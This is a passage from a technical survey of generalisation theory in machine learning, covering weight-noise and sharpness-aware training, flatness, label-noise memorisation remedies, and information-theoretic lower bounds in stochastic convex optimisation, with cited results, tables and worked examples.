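| Gaussian model perturbation, k = 10 | 97.09 | 94.45 | 75.09 |

On CIFAR-100, random perturbation raised accuracy by 2.3 points with three draws and 2.9 with ten. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.3 points for both ordinary training and the ten-draw version, so these gains are unlikely to be due to chance. The gains on the other two datasets were below 1 point, and a rival method did slightly better on each. With PreActResNet18, adversarial perturbation was ahead on all three datasets. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 78.49 per cent, compared with 78.07 for ten random draws and 75.69 for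 ordinary training.

Wang and Mao ran only their own method. They copied all the other results, including those for ordinary training, from Zheng and colleagues, so differences in code or tuning could account for part of the gain. The comparison also reports only test accuracy. That is what a user cares about, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from a smaller generalisation gap or a better fit to the training data.

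### Random and worst-case perturbations

Foret and colleagues developed sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the best-known relative of these methods, at about the same time as adversarial model perturbation. At each step, SAM moves the weights a fixed distance r in the direction that increases the batch loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The displacement again adds no noise to the output.

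Near a minimum, a random change to the weights of length r raises the loss by r²·Tr(H)/(2d) on average, where H is the Hessian and d is the number of weights. The worst change of the same length raises it by r²/2 times the largest curvature. For 11 million weights, a Hessian trace of 1,000 and a largest curvature of 50, the worst change raises the loss 550,000 times as much as the average random one. Random noise therefore has to be far longer to have a noticeable effect.

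Han, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026), in *Probing SAM Perturbations Through Statistical Replay*, tested this on a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation and averaged the accuracies over the last 50 of 250 epochs and three random seeds. Only the last three rows of the table used weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero. All figures are percentages.

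| Training method | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 100.0 | 78.1 | 21.9 |
| Weight noise, 0.0625 | 98.5 | 79.5 | 19.0 |
| Weight noise, 0.075 | 95.7 | 80.1 | 15.6 |
| Weight noise, 0.0875 | 89.8 | 79.6 | 10.2 |
| SGD with weight decay | 99.0 | 76.7 | 22.3 |
| SAM in a random direction | 99.0 | 76.5 | 22.6 |
| SAM | 100.0 | 80.5 | 19.5 |

When Han and colleagues replaced SAM's chosen direction with a random one of the same length, the benefit disappeared. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.075 in each weight, which gives a noise vector of length about 250, came close to SAM's validation accuracy. It reduced the gap between training and validation accuracy by 6.3 points compared with plain SGD, but 4.3 points came from lower training accuracy and only 2.0 from higher validation accuracy. Slightly stronger noise reduced the gap by another 5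 points but lowered validation accuracy. SAM reached the highest validation accuracy while fitting the training data perfectly, and its gap was wider than that of any of the noisy networks.

In another 2026 comparison, random noise gave no benefit. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with noise strengths measured relative to the largest weight in each filter. The aim was to train networks for analogue chips, whose physical imperfections disturb the weights during use. This noise stays in the deployed model, so the experiment separates the two roles of noise. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, using the best training strength for each row.

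| Noise in the deployed weights | SGD | Trained with weight noise | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 79.0 | 81.2 |
| 0.02 | 77.2 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| 0.03 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| 0.05 | 56.2 | 71.0 | 66.5 |
| 0.07 | 47.1 | 61.4 | 53.6 |

Training with weight noise is worthwhile if the deployed weights will be noisy. It worked best when the training noise was stronger than the noise at deployment. Without noise at deployment, none of the six training noise strengths matched plain SGD, while a small SAM perturbation added 1.8 points.

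The three studies' settings differ too much to give one figure for the benefit of random noise. The unperturbed loss made up half of Wang and Mao's objective, while the two 2026 studies used only perturbed gradients. The study that found no gain also had a stronger baseline on CIFAR-100, at 79 per cent compared with 72 per cent where noise helped. Perhaps weight noise mainly makes up for missing regularisation, as gradient noise seems to make up for poor starting weights. All three studies used image classifiers of modest size, so they are weak evidence about fine-tuning large language models.

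### Is flatness the explanation?

SAM may succeed for reasons other than flatness. For small r, the worst loss within distance r is about Lₛ(w) + r·|∇Lₛ(w)|, so to first order SAM penalises the length of the gradient rather than the curvature. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise this mismatch in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*. Their variant fixes the size of the loss increase instead of the distance moved, which shifts the emphasis to curvature. They report better results than SAM on a range of tasks, which is some evidence for the flatness explanation.

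Other evidence complicates the curvature explanation. SAM works better when it computes its perturbation from smaller batches, although larger batches would more accurately estimate the direction that most increases the full training loss. Luo, Harandi and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling m-Sharpness Through the Structure of Stochastic Gradient Noise*, attribute this to randomness in the batch gradients, which creates an implicit penalty based on their variance. Han and colleagues also penalised the Hessian trace and the largest curvature directly. Both penalties generally performed better than SGD but much worse than SAM. They applied only to the network's final layer, so the result does not rule out a role for curvature in other layers.

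Flatness can also differ between networks that make identical predictions. If a network predicts a·b·x and its loss is half the squared error, the Hessian trace is (a² + b²)x² when the network fits an example exactly. The trace is 2x² for a = b = 1 and about 100x² for a = 10 and b = 0.1, although the predictions are the same. The layers of many real networks can be rescaled in the same way. Gaussian model perturbation can therefore lower its penalty without changing the predictions. By contrast, multiplying a by 10 and dividing b by 10 in every trained network leaves the mutual information I(S;W) unchanged.

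Researchers have responded with measures of sharpness that such rescaling does not change. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, applied two of them to several types of image classifier. Among networks trained without regularisation, flatter solutions tended to have smaller gaps. But networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation or SAM often ended in sharper minima than the unregularised ones and still generalised better. Among those trained with both augmentation and SAM, flatness was not clearly related to the gap. A correlation within one training method is therefore weak evidence that a new method will help by making solutions flatter.

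However, Mason-Williams and colleagues cite an experiment on grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later generalises. Preventing the network from becoming flatter made it harder to leave the memorisation phase. Because the experimenters intervened on flatness, the result is stronger evidence than a correlation, but only for this unusual kind of training.

Flatness can mislead when it comes from missing data. If a word appears in none of the training emails, for example, a spam filter's training loss stays flat as the weight for that word changes. Any value of the weight fits those emails equally well, including one that misclassifies every future email containing the word.

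Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, proved that this kind of failure can be severe even for smooth convex losses. They used a very strict definition of flatness, which requires the training loss to be zero throughout a ball around the solution. In one of their problems, a flat solution has a population loss that does not shrink with more data, while a sharp solution generalises as well as possible. They also showed that gradient descent on the worst loss within a fixed distance finds a flat solution, but one that can generalise badly. SAM can converge to a sharp minimum and generalise badly in a setting where ordinary gradient descent is known to do well. These worst-case constructions don't predict what SAM will do on photographs, but they rule out any general theorem that a flat training loss guarantees a small generalisation gap.

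### Noise too small to change the network

Noise can also improve a guarantee without changing the model. Fathollah Pour and Ashtiani (2022) studied Gaussian noise added between the layers of a network instead of to its weights in *Benefits of Additive Noise in Composing Classes with Bounded Capacity*. They bounded the capacity of the whole set of possible networks, measured by the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the set.

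Composing two simple sets of functions can produce a set with unlimited capacity. For example, one layer might multiply an input x between 0 and 1 by a weight w between 0 and 1, and the next might take the reciprocal. The combination 1/(wx) can magnify a tiny difference in w without limit. Adding noise between the layers prevents this, because it makes two nearly equal outputs of the first layer almost indistinguishable, and by the data-processing inequality the second layer cannot make them easier to distinguish.

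In preliminary experiments on MNIST, noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻²⁴⁰ was enough to improve on earlier bounds of this type, as measured by the number of examples needed before a bound becomes informative. The noise did not change accuracy on the training or test data. This is expected, because double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 10⁻²⁴⁰ to an ordinary activation does not change the stored number.

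Mutual-information bounds can also improve without any meaningful change to the algorithm. Suppose an algorithm outputs the average of 60,000 Gaussian examples with variance 1, plus noise of standard deviation 10⁻²⁴⁰. The formula for the noisy average gives I(S;W′) ≈ 547 nats, whereas without the noise the mutual information is infinite. For any loss between 0 and 1, the noise reduces the basic bound on the generalisation gap from infinity to 0.07, even though it is far too small to change the stored output.

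## Training on data with wrong labels

A wrong label is the clearest case of information that a model should not keep. If someone labels a photograph of a cat "lorry" by accident, nothing in the image points to "lorry", so a network can reproduce the label only by storing it, which doesn't help with any new photograph. In the earlier examples, noise mostly removed useful and useless information together. Wrong labels are in principle separate from the useful information, so limiting the information a model stores should help more here than anywhere else.

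Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, measure that part on its own. Write X for the n inputs in the training sample and Y for their labels. Then

I(S;W) = I(W;X) + I(W;Y|X).

The last term, the label information, is how much someone who already has the inputs can learn about the labels from the weights. When a network fits random errors in the labels, this term grows in proportion to n, so the basic bound stops shrinking with more data.

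Ordinary training rewards label information. Harutyunyan's thesis, *On information captured by neural networks* (2023), uses a decomposition by Achille and Soatto in which the expected total cross-entropy on the training sample has three parts:

H(Y|X) + (mismatch between the true label probabilities and the network's) − I(W;Y|X).

The first part is the uncertainty about the labels given the inputs, which training cannot change. The third part, I(W;Y|X), is subtracted, so a network can lower its training loss by memorising labels. Adding I(W;Y|X) as a penalty would cancel this term exactly and leave only the mismatch to minimise.

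### What it costs to fit wrong labels

Suppose a classifier with k classes has a training error rate of r. Anyone with the inputs and the weights can compute its n predictions. To recover the training labels, that person must also learn which predictions disagree with them, which takes at most h(r) nats per example, where h(r) is the entropy of an event with probability r. For each disagreement there are k − 1 other classes to choose from. Therefore

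H(Y|X) − I(W;Y|X) ≤ n · [h(r) + r·ln(k − 1)].

This is a form of Fano's inequality. Suppose each MNIST label has an 80 per cent chance of changing to a random wrong digit, which gives an uncertainty of 2.26 nats per label. The training error must be at least 80 per cent with no label information, and at least 40.5 per cent with one bit per example. A perfect fit requires all 2.26 nats per label, or about 135,000 nats for the full training set, which puts the basic bound on the gap above 1.

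In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) followed this process in a small fully connected network. They changed a fixed share of MNIST labels to random wrong digits and trained for 200 epochs, with ten runs at each error rate. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points. The gaps are calculated from their accuracies and compare accuracy on the training labels with accuracy on new labels that contain errors at the same rate.

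| Wrong labels | Mislabelled training images given their true class, epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Gap around epoch 5 | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.3 | 97.3 | 85.5 | 1 | 30 |
| 40 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 65.9 | 1 | 58 |
| 60 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 43.0 | 1 | 77 |
| 80 | 82.8 | 86.3 | 20.0 | 2 | 85 |

The network first learned to recognise digits and gave most mislabelled images their true class. It began to fit the wrong labels after about ten epochs, when test accuracy had already peaked. At a 40 per cent error rate, the final training error of 1.3 per cent implies at least 1.45 nats of label information per image. The basic bound is then at least 0.85, which is loose compared with the actual gap of 0.58. However, the information, the gap and the loss on new data all rise together here, unlike in mean estimation.

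### When wrong labels can be learned

The argument assumes that label errors are random given the input, but people's mistakes often aren't. *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) points out that human errors depend on features of the image, so a network may learn them as a pattern without memorising individual labels. If annotators regularly call small deer "dogs", H(Y|X) is low for those images. A network can then repeat the mistake with little or no label information, so penalising I(W;Y|X) would not correct it.

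A randomly chosen wrong label can still carry information about the true class. Baygorrea and Gomes also trained a network on data in which every label was a random incorrect digit, so each label effectively meant "not this digit". Test accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, far below the 10 per cent expected from guessing, because the network had learned not to predict the correct digit. Its predictions on new images carried about 0.09 nats of information about the true class. When the labels were uniformly random over all ten digits, accuracy was 10.1 per cent and the information was close to zero.

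Harutyunyan's thesis cites several theoretical settings in which a model memorises noisy labels and its test error barely changes, although in typical deep-learning settings memorising them substantially increases test error.

### Predicting gradients without the label

The label information is too hard to compute for a direct penalty, so Harutyunyan and colleagues limit the label information in the gradients instead. If the classifier's updates reveal nothing about the labels, neither do its final weights. Their main method, LIMIT, trains a second, auxiliary network to predict the gradients. Each step works as follows:

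1. The classifier processes a batch of inputs, and the loss gives the true gradient at its final layer. This calculation uses the labels.
2. The auxiliary network predicts that gradient without access to the labels.
3. The auxiliary network's own weights move to make its prediction closer to the true gradient, with a penalty on the length of the prediction to limit its capacity.
4. The classifier takes a step using the predicted gradient. Backpropagation passes this gradient to the earlier layers without using the labels again.

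With cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the class scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the given label and 0 elsewhere. Predicting the gradient is therefore much like predicting the label from the image. For the cat labelled "lorry", a good auxiliary network predicts the gradient that the label "cat" would give, and the classifier learns from that instead of from the wrong label.

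Noise has two roles in the theory. In a simpler version of the method, the classifier uses its true gradients but is penalised when the auxiliary network cannot predict them. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation below 10⁻⁹ keeps the information finite here and has no significant effect on training. In LIMIT, the algorithm can draw the gradient from a distribution around the prediction. Pensia and colleagues' formula for gradient noise then bounds the information each step can give about the labels, but these bounds add up as training revisits examples. With ten class scores, a predicted gradient no longer than 1 and noise of variance 1 in each component, the bound is 0.48 nats per visit to an example. After five visits the total exceeds ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, the most information a ten-class label can hold.

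Harutyunyan and colleagues preferred a version that uses the predicted gradient without adding this noise, so the limit no longer applies. Hiding the labels from the auxiliary network's input does not provide a substitute for the limit, because the network trains on gradients that depend on those labels. According to the thesis, its bound on gradient information holds only if the auxiliary network's weights are constant or depend only on the inputs. An auxiliary network large enough to memorise the labels could pass them all to the classifier. In practice, LIMIT therefore relies on the auxiliary network's limited capacity and the tendency of networks to learn general patterns first.

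Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with 80 per cent of the labels wrong. The classifier generalised well to clean validation data, and its training accuracy settled at 20 per cent, the ideal value when only 20 per cent of the labels are right. With dropout or weight decay, the same four-layer network soon passed 20 per cent training accuracy and generalised poorly, even though they had tuned both regularisers on validation data. They also report large gains over standard training, and better results than competing methods, on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on Clothing1M, a large collection of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors.

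LIMIT may be hard to apply to other problems. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes an attempt to use it to adapt a classifier from one data source to another. Training was unstable and the settings were hard to tune, so the final method used predicted labels instead of predicted gradients.

### Neural variable risk minimisation

Xie, He and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Neural Variability for Deep Learning*, perturb the weights instead. They took the idea from neuroscience, where the same stimulus produces a somewhat different response in the brain each time. Their method, neural variable risk minimisation (NVRM), is Gaussian model perturbation with no weight on the unperturbed loss. Each step uses one draw of the noise ε, which has standard deviation b in each weight:

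w_t = w_{t−1} − η·∇Lₛ(w_{t−1} + ε_{t−1}).

To build this into an ordinary optimiser, Xie and colleagues store the noisy weights ŵ = w + ε and update them by

ŵ_t = ŵ_{t−1} − η·∇Lₛ(ŵ_{t−1}) + ε_t − ε_{t−1}.

Each update removes the old noise and adds newly sampled noise. After the last update, the algorithm subtracts the remaining noise, so the deployed network has none.

Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs, with ten runs per setting. They changed 10 to 40 per cent of the labels to the next class in the list in one set of tests, and 20 to 80 per cent to a random class in another. SGD eventually memorised almost all the wrong labels. With b = 0.05, NVRM stopped fitting when its training error was close to the share of wrong labels, and its test accuracy stayed higher than SGD's. Larger learning rates, which strengthen SGD's own gradient noise, only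 delayed memorisation.

A plausible explanation is that random perturbations disrupt the precise weight adjustments needed to fit a single mislabelled image, but preserve patterns shared by thousands of images. On correctly labelled data, NVRM clearly narrowed the generalisation gap but raised test accuracy only slightly, so much of the reduction must have come from lower training accuracy.

### Does the theorem explain the result?

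Xie and colleagues claim that their theory guarantees strictly better generalisation. For a loss between 0 and 1, their mutual-information theorem is

E[L(W + ε)] − E[Lₛ(W)] ≤ √(I(S; W + ε)/(2n)) + δ,

where δ limits how much the noise changes the training loss. The population loss on the left is that of the noisy weights, but NVRM deploys W. The theorem covers the deployed network only with Wang and Mao's assumption that the noise does not lower the population loss on average, and it then covers plain SGD equally well. NVRM's possible advantage lies in a smaller δ, which is flatness again.

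The data-processing inequality shows that W + ε carries less information than W alone, but it doesn't compare the W that NVRM finds with the different W that SGD finds. A lower upper bound also doesn't imply a smaller gap, as the noisy average showed.

The companion PAC-Bayesian bound has a similar problem. Xie and colleagues set its expected relative entropy equal to the mutual information, although their prior, a fixed Gaussian centred on zero, need not match the algorithm's average output. Their weight decay of 0.0001 gives the prior a standard deviation of 100, so the relative entropy at b = 0.05 is about 7.1 nats per weight. For 10 million weights and 50,000 examples, the bound on the generalisation gap is about 151. Doubling b lowers the bound, as it should, but only to 143, which is still too large to constrain accuracy.

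One of their own experiments also fits poorly with an account based on mutual information alone. On CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent wrong labels, they compared NVRM with a method that adds noise at every update and never removes it. Both did better than SGD, but NVRM's best result was nearly seven points better than the other method's. The data-processing argument covers noise that stays in the output, which was less effective here.

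Xie and colleagues extend the argument to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains on a new task. They trained a network with two hidden layers on five versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels in a different fixed random order. With NVRM at b = 0.03, the network forgot the first version much more slowly than with ordinary training. NVRM also improved elastic weight consolidation, an established method that protects the weights most important to earlier tasks.

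The information argument doesn't explain this either. Training on task B can only reduce the information the weights contain about task A's data, but that is equally true of ordinary training. Replacing every weight with a random number would reduce both this information and the expected generalisation gap on task A to zero, because the network would do equally badly on training and test examples. Forgetting raises the training loss on task A, which mutual information does not limit. Robustness to small weight changes is a better explanation, since training on a new task also changes the weights.

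### Adding errors on purpose

One can also put noise into the objective by corrupting correct labels. *DisturbLabel* (2016) introduced this for image classifiers as a way to reduce overfitting, with a small fraction of labels replaced at random during training. Suppose each label has a 10 per cent chance of replacement by a uniformly random one of ten classes, drawn afresh each time the example appears. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the average loss is

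0.9 × (loss on the given label) + 0.1 × (average loss over all ten labels).

Averaged over the random labels, the training objective is exactly that of label smoothing, which trains towards a probability of 0.91 for the given class and 0.01 for each of the others. The random variation around this average mostly cancels out over training. It does little to hide the original labels, because an observer who saw the same example 100 times, with a newly drawn label each time, could easily identify the most common one.

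If the errors are drawn once and then fixed, the data-processing inequality limits how much information the weights can contain about the original labels. But if 10 per cent of ten-class labels are changed to wrong ones, the limit is still 1.76 nats per label. The mutual-information bound allows only 0.005 nats per label for a generalisation gap of 0.05. To lower the limit that far, about 87 per cent of the labels would have to be wrong, and at 90 per cent they would contain no information about the original labels.

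The evidence for fresh label errors is modest. *DisturbLabel* reports that they reduce overfitting and that combining them with dropout works better than either method alone. *Disturbing Target Values for Neural Network Regularization* (2021) repeats the argument that randomly replacing labels regularises more strongly than label smoothing because it is stochastic, and extends the idea to noise on numerical targets. *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (2021) avoids corrupting useful examples by adding images from outside the known classes and giving them new random labels at each step. It argues that the extra gradient noise helps training escape poor minima.

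Label errors that stay the same throughout training clearly reduce test accuracy. In Baygorrea and Gomes's experiment, test accuracy at the best possible stopping time was 98.6 per cent with correct labels and 97.3 per cent with a fifth of them wrong. Their network had no other regularisation, so label noise had room to help if it could.

### Early stopping and robust losses

Since networks usually learn the true pattern first, the simplest remedy is to stop training before they memorise the errors. A validation set can show when to stop, even if its labels contain the same kind of errors. With a share p of labels changed to random wrong digits, a classifier whose true accuracy is a agrees with the noisy labels at a rate of

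a(1 − p) + (1 − a)p/9.

Expected accuracy on the noisy labels rises with true accuracy a whenever p is below 0.9, so the model that scores highest on noisy labels is also the most accurate, apart from sampling error. At p = 0.8, a one-point gain in true accuracy raises the noisy score by only 0.11 points, so comparing models requires more validation examples.

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, propose Label Wave, a method for deciding when to stop training without a validation set. It counts how many training examples change their predicted class from one epoch to the next. The count falls while the network learns general patterns and rises when it starts to fit wrong labels, so Label Wave stops training at the first minimum. Yuan and colleagues report that Label Wave also improves other methods for noisy labels.

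Baygorrea and Gomes compared these rules on MNIST. The table gives the test accuracy lost, in percentage points, relative to the best epoch of the same run.

| Stopping rule | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train for all 200 epochs | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
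| 1,000 noisy validation labels | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Label Wave | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Each of the good rules preserves nearly all the accuracy that would have been lost to memorisation. Baygorrea and Gomes chose this Label Wave setting using clean labels, but another setting they report lost at most 3.0 points. Results were similar on Fashion-MNIST, with other optimisers, and when errors always moved a label to the next class. Adding weight decay while training for the full 200 epochs hardly helped.

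The loss on each example also identifies most of the wrong labels. Averaged over the first ten epochs, the loss was higher for a random mislabelled image than for a random correctly labelled one between 97.7 and 99.9 per cent of the time. Many methods use this difference to discard or relabel suspicious examples.

Robust losses reduce the influence of examples whose labels the network gives a low probability, without changing the data. Generalised cross-entropy, a common choice, is (1 − f^q)/q, where f is the probability the network gives to the label and q is between 0 and 1. Its gradient is f^q times that of ordinary cross-entropy. With q = 0.7, a label with a probability of 0.001 has less than 1 per cent of the influence it has under ordinary cross-entropy, so a cat labelled "lorry" has little effect on a network that has already learned to recognise cats.

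*Conformal Margin Risk Minimization* (2026) adds a term to four losses, including ordinary and generalised cross-entropy, and tests it on CIFAR-100 with up to 40 per cent of the labels wrong. The term raised accuracy by an average of 1.34 points across the losses and noise levels.

Direct comparisons of these remedies with LIMIT or NVRM are hard to find in benchmarks from 2025 and 2026. Both methods showed large gains over training to the end, but so does early stopping, which needs no auxiliary network or added noise. The ranking may also depend on the kind of label error. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) warns that most tests use artificial label errors and that benchmark design can strongly affect which method appears best.

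## Convex problems where the information stays high

When a network memorises wrong labels, the information in its weights and its generalisation gap rise together. In some convex problems, however, the gap shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but the usual information bounds do not shrink, because every accurate learner has to retain information about a constant fraction of its training examples.

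### Stochastic convex optimisation

In stochastic convex optimisation, the loss ℓ(w, z) is convex in the weights w for every example z, and the learner looks for weights with a low population loss. The standard conditions are that the gradients have bounded length and the weights lie in a ball. The gradient bound and the ball's radius are both 1 here unless stated otherwise, since other values only rescale the results. A learner's excess loss is its expected population loss minus the lowest population loss in the ball. With n examples, the smallest excess loss that any algorithm can guarantee is of order 1/√n, regardless of the number of weights.

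Not every algorithm achieves this. Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, points out that some methods with a low training loss overfit unless n grows with the number of weights d. Gradient descent avoids the problem if it takes many tiny steps. Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, quote a limit of 4η√T + 4ηT/n on its generalisation error after T steps of size η. The proof relies on stability, meaning that replacing one training example hardly moves the final weights. With T = n² and η = 1/n^1.5, each term is 4/√n, and the training loss is within about 1/(2√n) of its minimum. For n = 10,000, the excess loss is at most about 0.085, regardless of the number of weights.

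Haghifam and colleagues also adapt the information bounds to this setting:

E[gap] ≤ √(2·I(S;W)/n) and E[gap] ≤ √(8·CMI/n).

The first bound is within a factor of 2 of the true generalisation gap for at least one learner and problem.

### Weights that mark the training examples

Suppose each example is a vector with a 1 in one of 2n² positions, chosen at random, and 0 everywhere else. The loss is −w·z. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises the weight at each position where a sample example has its 1 and leaves the other weights at zero. With the settings above, the raised weights reach about 1/√n. The training loss is then about −1/√n, while the population loss is almost zero, because a fresh example nearly always has its 1 at a position whose weight is still zero. The gap is therefore about 1/√n, consistent with the stability bound.

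In nearly every one of the n pairs that define CMI, the training example is the one whose position has a non-zero weight, because only about one coincidence of positions is expected among the 2n examples. CMI is therefore close to its cap of n ln 2 nats, and the bound stays near 2.4 for every n. One can identify the training examples just as well from the losses, since in those pairs the training example has a loss of −1/√n and the other example has a loss of 0. Haghifam and colleagues use this example to show that the individual-sample, functional and evaluated forms of the bound fail too.

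Adding noise only in the proof would fix the bound here. Every weight vector in the ball has a training loss within about 1/√n of zero, and its population loss is even closer to zero. An analyst could therefore replace the output with pure noise in the proof, which would remove all the information and change each loss by at most about 2/√n.

Their main counterexample makes noise expensive. Each example is a list of d independent fair bits, and the loss is

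ℓ(w, z) = Σ zᵢwᵢ² + λ·w·z + max(0, w₁, …, w_d),

where λ is a tiny positive number. This loss is convex, with gradients no longer than 4. The number of weights is enormous, 1.5n²·2ⁿ, so by chance about 1.5n² positions have a 0 in all n training examples. Haghifam and colleagues call these the bad coordinates.

At the other positions, the quadratic term keeps the weight very close to zero. At a bad coordinate, the first two terms vanish from the training loss and only the last one acts. It pushes the weight away from zero, and by the end of training each bad coordinate is exactly one step, η, from where it started. (The last term has no unique gradient when several weights tie for the largest, so the proof fixes a rule for choosing one.)

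These marks reveal which examples were in the training sample. A training example has a 0 at every bad coordinate, whereas a fresh example does with probability about 2^(−1.5n²). For n = 20, there are about 600 bad coordinates among 629 million weights, so this probability is about 1 in 10¹⁸⁰. The positions of the marks alone carry about 8,900 nats. In general, CMI is of order n and I(S;W) is of order n³.

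Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The noise vector has length about σ√d, and the population loss includes half the squared length of w. With n = 20, noise of only 0.00004 per weight produces a vector of length about 1 and raises the loss by about 0.5. The marks are 0.005 high, more than a hundred times the noise, so they remain visible. Noise weak enough to leave the loss nearly unchanged leaves CMI of order n, and stronger noise changes the loss by a constant. The bound adds the information term to the changes in training and population loss, so no value of σ makes it shrink with n, even if the analyst chooses σ with full knowledge of the data distribution. The actual generalisation gap still shrinks like 1/√n. PAC-Bayesian bounds for the noisy weights fail in the same way.

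The failure depends partly on how one counts the changes in loss. The exact identity behind the analysis of SGD uses only the rise in training loss minus the rise in population loss, and in this example moderate noise raises both by nearly the same amount. Haghifam and colleagues use the sizes of the two changes instead, because using the difference can make the argument circular. With unlimited noise, the information vanishes and the difference equals the original generalisation gap. They leave open whether a different noisy substitute, such as the Gibbs algorithm, would work. The example is also extreme, with over 30 million weights per training example even at n = 20.

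### Lower bounds for every accurate learner

Later results need far fewer weights and cover every accurate learner, not just gradient descent. Livni uses examples with d independent coordinates, each equal to 1/√d or −1/√d, possibly with a slight bias towards one sign. The loss is |w − z|², so the task is to estimate a mean. Suppose a learner's excess loss is at most ε, with ε below 1/54, for every distribution when it has n examples. Then for some distribution, up to logarithmic factors,

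I(S;W) is at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶).

The best learners for this loss reach an excess of order 1/n, so they carry information of order at least d/n. The basic bound on the gap is then at least of order √d/n, which grows without limit as d increases, although the true gap does not depend on d. The constant in Livni's proof is about 3 × 10⁻²⁹, so the theorem describes how the information grows but gives no useful numbers.

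The upper bounds on I(S;W) for the Gibbs algorithm and Langevin dynamics are consistent with the theorem, even though they do not contain the dimension d. Livni explains that the theorem covers only accurate learners, and that these algorithms need a larger β to stay accurate as d grows, which raises the bounds. More generally, adding noise either makes the learner inaccurate or removes too little information.

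A large I(S;W) could still come from a single memorised example, since one example contains up to d bits. Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, exclude this by working with CMI, to which each training example can contribute at most one bit. They use the same kind of data with the loss −w·z. Their theorem requires that

- the learner has an excess loss of at most ε, for ε below some constant, with probability at least 1 − δ on every distribution, where δ is at most ε;
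- the number of weights d is at least of order n² log n.

For some distribution, CMI is then at least of order 1/ε². If the loss also includes ½|w|², which makes it strongly convex, the lower bound is of order 1/ε, and δ must be below order 1/n². The smallest sufficient sample sizes are also of order 1/ε² and 1/ε. A learner that uses its data efficiently therefore has CMI of order n in both cases, so its CMI bound does not shrink as n grows. Measuring the information about each selection bit separately gives the same result.

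The lower bound is tight, because a learner can train on about 1/ε² randomly chosen examples and ignore the rest, and its CMI is then no larger than the number of examples it uses. The CMI bound therefore still gives a guarantee that improves with more data, but more slowly than a direct analysis does. With CMI of order 1/ε², the bound on the gap is of order 1/(ε√n). A guarantee on the excess loss can't be smaller than either this bound or ε, so the best choice is ε = n^(−1/4). For n = 10,000 that is 0.1, ignoring constants, compared with 0.01 from a direct analysis. Livni had described this subsampling method and asked whether any learner could do substantially better, and the theorem of Attias and colleagues implies that none can.

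They also show that this information permits a membership attack. An adversary who knows the data distribution and sees the weights can identify on the order of 1/ε² training examples while almost never mistaking a fresh example for one of them. As a related consequence, no efficient learner for these problems can reconstruct its output from a small subset of the sample, the way a support vector machine can from its support vectors.

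Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in $\ell_p$ Stochastic Convex Optimization*, connect this kind of tracing to differential privacy. For ordinary Euclidean length, they consider learners with expected excess loss ε between about 1/√n and about

√(d/(n² ln(1/ξ))),

where ξ is the adversary's false-positive rate. There is a problem on which every such learner lets the adversary identify, on average, at least of order 1/ε² training examples. With ε near 1/√n, that is a constant fraction of the sample, and d needs to be only of order n ln(1/ξ).

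The upper end of that range is close to the lowest excess loss that a differentially private learner can achieve, which is about √d/n when d is larger than n. For n = 10,000 and d = 1,000,000, this is 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Above this level, a learner can be private, so that nobody can reliably trace its training examples, but a learner with a loss well below it must reveal many of its examples. Voitovych and colleagues prove similar results for other ways of measuring length, although the best private loss is unknown for some of these.

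This sharp division does not extend to classification. No private algorithm can learn threshold classifiers on an infinite domain, yet the number of training examples that an adversary can be sure of tracing grows no faster than the VC dimension times log² n, which is a tiny fraction of the sample when n is large.

### Why accuracy forces information

The lower bounds rely on fingerprinting lemmas, named after codes for tracing copies of digital data. A Gaussian version shows how they work. Let the unknown mean μ have d independent Gaussian coordinates with variance v/d, so its length is about √v. Each example z is μ plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1/d per coordinate. The loss for weights w is −w·z, so a good learner has to point its weights along μ.

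Everything the learner knows about μ comes from the sample average M. The best estimate of μ from M is M multiplied by nv/(nv + 1), so the output W can be aligned with μ only by being aligned with M. But M also contains the chance error M − μ, which is specific to this sample, and the learner cannot tell the two parts apart. Taking expectations gives

E[W·(M − μ)] = E[W·μ]/(nv).

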